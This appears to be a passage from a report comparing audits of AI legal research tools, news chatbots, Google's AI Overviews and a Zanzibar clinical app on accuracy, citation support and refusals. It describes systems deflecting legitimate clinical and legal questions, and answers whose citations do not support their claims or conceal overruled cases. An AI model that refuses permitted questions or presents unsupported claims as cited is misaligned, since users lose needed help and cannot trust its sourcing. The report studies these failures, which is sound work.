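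The graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then marked a correct answer as grounded if its citations established its main points, misgrounded if they did not, and ungrounded if it had none. A cited authority had to support the point and be valid law in the right jurisdiction. In the table, "hallucinated" means incorrect or misgrounded, and "incomplete" means refused or ungrounded.

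| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers far more often than any other system tested. It searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, which often don't cover the question. But even its other answers were no more reliable than Westlaw's.

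An answer can cite a real authority that doesn't establish its claim. Lexis+ AI stated that a new Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, citing *Byrd v. State*, a real case in which the court described that law but struck it down. A checker that compared the claim with the court's description of the law could easily accept it, because the error is apparent only from the court's decision. Similarly, Westlaw's tool said a court had recognized users' rights over their digital creations, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced.

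LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out overruled cases, so users would not see the document that reveals the error.

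These rates are for the products as they were in spring 2024. The study doesn't cover the second-generation tool that LexisNexis released soon after the test.

### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger test of news questions. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, using 30 core questions such as what the Ukraine minerals deal is. DW reported that journalists graded about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

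Radiodays Europe reports that 45% of the answers had a significant problem. The rate was 76% for Gemini and between 30% and 37% for the other three, which averaged about 34%. Sourcing problems, such as a quotation that didn't support the claim, affected 31% of answers, while about 20% had problems with accuracy, so an answer with a significant problem wasn't always false.

The assistants declined fewer than 1% of the questions. The companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault, which is reasonable when the answer is well documented. A low refusal rate is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness. In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, more than half of the answers had significant problems, so the assistants had improved slightly since then.

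### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about false claims spreading online. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The last two rows below follow from those figures.

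| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard considers the drop in refusals a key factor in the rise in false answers, and the figures are consistent with this. For every 100 questions, the chatbots gave 31 more answers, which could account for the 17 additional false answers and 14 additional debunks.

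The comparison can't establish the cause, however. The chatbots had changed in other ways, and NewsGuard draws its questions from claims circulating at the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that companies had also given the chatbots access to the web, where they could find the false claims. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, yet a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time, as The Decoder reported. Because it had no refusals in 2024, a drop in refusals can't explain that change. Isolating the effect of refusals would require running the same model on the same questions with and without permission to decline.

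It isn't clear that the chatbots got worse overall. In its report for June 2025, NewsGuard counted refusals as failures along with false answers, and by that measure failures fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. If debunking a false claim earns 1 point and refusing to answer earns 0, the 2025 chatbots do better only if repeating the claim loses less than about 0.8 points.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round and NewsGuard's May round each used only ten claims, so a few unusually difficult ones could noticeably change the average.

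NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran another test in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact checks. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the false story at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

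Six chatbots with web access debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. Some of the other answers included useful warnings but gave them too late. Meta AI attributed one story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

NPR also tested the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Google's summaries appeared for all but three of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk them. Ask Practical Law AI showed a similar pattern of answering less often and being less reliable when it did answer.

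Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about claims both before and after it published articles correcting them.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that link to web pages. Three tests in 2026 checked whether those pages support what the summaries state.

Oumi, a company that makes software for checking claims, ran the first of these audits at the request of *The New York Times*. According to Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Oumi searched for the questions in SimpleQA, a public set of difficult factual questions, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers and its own model to check the citations. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used trending Google searches and had a language model compare each claim with the linked pages. Agnoli, Barna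 and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used health questions from HealthBench, a test set with grading criteria written by physicians.

| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of searches | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Difficult facts | Trending searches | Health |
| Searches that produced an overview | – | 13.7% | 96.4% |
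| Overviews checked for support | 1,609 | 7,491 | 3,474 |
| Checked claims that the linked pages supported | 67% | 89% | 57% |

Google states that it shows an overview when it has high confidence in the overview's quality and the overview adds to the ordinary results. A missing overview can therefore be an abstention that the user isn't told about. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions, but only 9.5% of other trending searches. Health questions almost always produced one, even though mistakes about health can do serious harm.

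Oumi found that the overviews answered 91% of the questions correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. An overview counted as correct if it gave the right answer, but full support required every claim in it to be supported.

The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* describes two of the errors. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987. The museum opened in 1986, but a linked Wikipedia page gave both years. The incorrect answer was therefore traceable to a source, and a check that looked only for a matching statement would have accepted it. In the other case, Google found no record that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organization's website, which listed him.

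Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025 with those from early 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On the 158 questions it could compare, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Answers that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. *The New York Times* gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's chart they are shares of all answers. Among correct answers, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

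Xu and colleagues found that the linked pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Two people reviewed 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98. The true rate of unsupported claims may still be lower than 11%, because the researchers did not read linked social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Some weather forecasts also looked unsupported because the linked pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

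Agnoli and colleagues used a small classifier to check support and GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The classifier found support for 47% of the cited statements it could check. Comparison with human judgements showed that the classifier was too strict, and correcting for this gave the 57% in the table, plus or minus about 12 points. One overview's advice to a parent, to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, did not appear on any of the linked pages.

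The physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions contained at least one of those claims. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness had no relationship with how well its links supported it, and overviews with no links scored about the same as the others. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer largely from memory or find links that fit an answer it has already written, but they can't tell which from outside the system.

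If support has no bearing on accuracy, removing unsupported claims would reduce coverage without making the remaining claims more reliable. But this test is weak because the classifier often disagreed with people, which tends to hide any relationship between support and accuracy. Missing content also accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost, and checking citations can't detect it.

### MAM-AI in Zanzibar

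*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an app that answers clinical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where internet access is unreliable. The app runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents, passes the best three to a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, and returns an answer with citations.

MAM-AI was not yet in use. A funding delay prevented a planned field test, so the evidence comes from test questions and language-model judges. The app works only in English, although people in Zanzibar speak Swahili.

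At first, the app was too cautious. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, it often just told the user to see a doctor. Ren rewrote its instructions to make it treat the user as a clinician and give concrete first steps before recommending a referral.

| | Original instructions | New instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deflected the question | 32.7% | 3.2% |
| Key facts included | 13.9% | 27.9% |
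| Potentially harmful answers | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| Dangerous answers | 0 | 1 |

Because the model, questions and documents stayed the same, this design can show cause, which NewsGuard's can't. The new instructions clearly reduced deflections. They may also have increased harm, but the difference of about nine answers could be due to chance. A second language model classified the one "dangerous" answer as standard first aid for choking, but no clinician has confirmed this.

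The choice of model mattered more. With the new instructions, another model of the same size, Gemma 3n, included more of the key facts but gave 11 answers that the judge rated dangerous. The second model also rated about ten of these dangerous. One of Gemma 3n's dangerous answers recommended giving a jaundiced newborn the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which can cause brain damage in such babies.

Ren tested faithfulness to the guidelines separately, by giving each model the right passages for 2,989 questions. An answer was unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or added a clinical claim that they didn't support. Refusals and omissions did not count as unfaithful, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

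With the new instructions, 3.3% of the deployed model's answers were unfaithful, compared with 6.5% of Gemma 3n's. After the rewrite, answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55, although contradictions fell from 51 to 44.

The 3.3% rate is probably too low, because GPT-5 reviewed only the answers that a first program had flagged as suspicious. When GPT-5 also examined a sample of 50 answers that the program had passed, the estimated rate rose to 23.1%. Ren sets that estimate aside because it penalizes long answers for medically sound advice that isn't in the three passages. However, such advice is an unsupported addition by Ren's own definition.

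Ren also examined whether the similarity between question and passage could show when the retrieved passages were too poor to use. Similarity scores ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the strictest cutoff kept more unsuitable passages than suitable ones. The app therefore has no reliable way to detect a question that its guidelines don't cover.

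### What users do with citations and refusals

Adding guideline passages did not improve MAM-AI's answers on average. Ren keeps the passages mainly so that clinicians can check the advice against its source, a benefit that depends on whether they do.

Studies of other systems suggest that many people won't check an answer against its sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), which Agnoli and colleagues cite, found that people trust a language model's answers more when they include citations. Agnoli and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources.

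A randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues describe, found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without any click by 33%. The overviews did not make users more satisfied. The experiment doesn't show how carefully people read the pages they opened, but people who opened none did not check the answer.

Checking an answer can also take considerable work. A lawyer verifying the Missouri camping answer would have had to read far enough into the opinion to learn that the court had struck down the law. Westlaw's tool wrote about 350 words per answer, twice as many as Ask Practical Law AI, so there was more to verify.

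Agarwal and Sen's experiment doesn't show how people respond when a system declines to answer. Abstention would prevent harm if users then looked for a better source, but it might achieve nothing if they asked another chatbot that answers everything.

### Why audits of the same product disagree

Two groups tested Google's AI Overviews in 2026. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated 57%. The gap suggests that an audit's design can greatly affect its results.

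Xu and colleagues' 74 health overviews came from trending searches, most of which were probably short, while the questions in the other study averaged 44 words and often described a complicated medical situation. Google and DuckDuckGo objected that NPR's questions were unlike normal searches. The objection is fair if someone treats the results as an error rate for all searches, but less so if the aim is to learn what happens when a person asks about a false story. NewsGuard's 35% likewise applies only to chatbot questions about false claims.

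The graders also differed, which explains some of the gap. On a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67% and Agnoli and colleagues' classifier for 54%, but even the human figure is far below 94.8%. Experts also disagree with one another. When another grader independently marked 48 of the legal answers, the final labels matched for 85.4%.

Google may also have changed the product between April and September. An audit can cause such changes. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Repeating those questions would now show an improvement, even if Bing still failed on similar ones. A fair repeat audit needs new questions of the same kind, plus some of the old ones to detect such fixes.

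Auditors also can't see every source that a product uses. Oumi assumed that Gemini had used the passages that the overviews linked to, but it may have used other parts of those pages, or sources that Google didn't show. Some claims that look unsupported may therefore have had support inside the system, though users still have no way to check them.
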